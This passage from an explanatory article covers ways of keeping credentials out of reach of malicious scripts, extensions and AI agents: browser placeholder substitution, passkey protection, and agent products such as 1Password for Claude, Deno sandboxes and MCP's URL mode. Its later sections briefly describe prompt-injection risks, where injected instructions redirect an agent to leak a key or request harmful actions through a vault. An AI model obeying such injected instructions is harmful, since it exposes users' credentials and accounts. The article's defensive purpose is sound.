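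Gautam, Yadav and colleagues (2025), in *Passwords and FIDO2 Are Meant To Be Secret*, built a way to keep the real password off the page. They developed an idea that two other researchers, Stock and Johns, had proposed about a decade earlier. Modern browsers don't let extensions change the contents of outgoing requests, so the original proposal couldn't work without changing the browser. The new design follows these steps:

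1. The password manager fills the password field with a random placeholder.
2. The user submits the form. The browser prepares a request containing the placeholder, which scripts and extensions may read.
3. After the last point at which extensions can read the request, the browser asks the password manager for a replacement. The manager supplies the real password, the name of the field and the site that should receive it.
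4. The browser makes the replacement only if the placeholder, field and site all match, then sends the request.

The order matters because an extension can read a request without altering the page. In a survey of 101,414 Chrome extensions from 2022, researchers found 4,169 with permission to read the contents of any web request. They didn't claim that many of these were malicious.

The researchers built the design into Firefox 107 and Bitwarden, an open-source password manager. *Passwords Are Meant to Be Secret* (Gautam, Yadav and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the study, compared it with two designs that replaced the placeholder with the real password sooner. A test extension that logged outgoing requests captured the real password from both of those designs, but only the placeholder from the one that replaced it later.

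To test compatibility, the researchers submitted credentials on 573 login pages from popular websites. On 554 of them, or 97%, the modified browser sent the same credentials as an ordinary one. Another 11 pages calculated a check value from the password field, which held the placeholder, so the value would not match the real password. The other eight changed the field's contents before sending them, so the browser could no longer find the placeholder.

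The researchers had no accounts on these sites, so they compared requests without confirming that logins succeeded. They tested login pages, but Dana needs to create an account. On a sign-up page, the placeholder would have to satisfy the site's password rules, and the browser might have to replace it in a confirmation field too. Replacing the placeholder took about 0.44 seconds on average, roughly a tenth of the total request time.

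### Attacks that remain

An attacker could try to make the website display the real password. If the site repeats unknown user names in an error message, a malicious script might change the form so that the password goes into the user-name field. The browser would send the real password, and the script could read it from the reply. The researchers call this a reflection attack. Checking the field name blocks most versions of it, and storing the exact address that should receive the password gives further protection.

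A script could also break the login form on purpose. Dana might think that her password manager had failed, copy the real password and paste it into the page, where the script could steal it. The researchers suggest extending placeholders to copied and typed passwords, but they haven't built this.

The design doesn't protect against a compromised browser or operating system. It also doesn't help if an attacker controlled how the password was generated, so placeholders are useful only after a trusted generator has created the password.

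Adopting the design would require work from browser makers. The prototype depends on Manifest V2, an older extension system that lets the password manager respond while the browser handles a request. Under the newer Manifest V3, the manager would have to register the placeholder and its rules in advance, and only the browser would check them. Gautam and colleagues describe this version but didn't build it. Individuals at browser companies said they liked the idea but couldn't say when anyone would have time to implement it.

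The same researchers adapted the method to FIDO2, the standard behind passkeys. A malicious script or extension can substitute the attacker's key while the user registers a passkey. The modified Firefox kept the real registration data away from the page and extensions, and the researchers' attacks failed. Websites would need to change two or three lines of code.

### Products that keep credentials away from the model

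Several products now let an assistant use a credential without receiving it. With 1Password for Claude, when Claude asks to sign in to a website, 1Password shows the user which login Claude has requested. If the user approves, 1Password fills in the login while Claude stops reading the page. According to The Next Web's *1Password lets Claude log you into websites without ever seeing your passwords*, 1Password then checks whether the page has exposed any secrets.

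In October 2025, a related service became available on Browserbase, which runs browsers for AI agents (1P_Blake, 2025, *Securing AI-driven browser workflows with Browserbase and 1Password*). Both products keep the password from the model, but the website still receives it. 1Password warns that a malicious or compromised page could trick a user into filling in one matching login.

Other products protect API keys with placeholders. In a sandbox from Deno, a company that makes software for running code, a program has a placeholder instead of the real key, and the developer specifies which web addresses may receive the real one. If an injected instruction makes the program send the placeholder to any other address, the attacker gets nothing useful.

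OpenClaw, an open-source agent, lets users type a secret into a masked prompt that sends it straight to a protected store. According to the project's documentation, the agent can still read any unprotected copy left on the computer.

*SlotGuard* (2026) describes a program that replaces secrets in an agent's text with references before the text reaches the company running the model, then restores the real values on the user's side when the model replies. This hides the secrets from the company, but a local plugin could still receive a real password if the model put the password's reference in a tool call.

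Since its November 2025 version, the Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification has forbidden servers from requesting passwords or API keys through ordinary forms. Servers must instead send the user to a web page, a method called URL mode. This keeps the information away from the host, according to the proposal for the feature. Vercel, a cloud company, says support varies between hosts.

URL mode does not protect against a malicious server, because the user enters the credential on a page the server chose. It also would not stop QuickText from returning a password of its own.

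These methods protect credentials from different parties:

| Method | Hides the credential from | Who or what may still receive it |
|---|---|---|
| 1Password for Claude | Claude and Anthropic | The website, and code able to read the page during filling |
| Deno sandbox | Code in the sandbox | The services approved for that key |
| OpenClaw masked prompt | The chat and the model | Programs that can read an unprotected copy |
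| *SlotGuard* | The company running the model | Local software and plugins given the restored value |
| MCP's URL mode | The host and the model | The server that asked for it |

Hiding a credential from an agent also doesn't stop the agent from misusing it. In a test described in *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026), an agent called an outside service through a vault without ever holding the key, and no unrelated website received the key. But an injected instruction could still lead an agent to ask the vault to perform a harmful action. The paper lists human approval and narrower permissions among the protections such a system still needs.

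All of these products start with an existing credential. 1Password's instructions for Claude, for instance, cover saved logins but not creating new ones.
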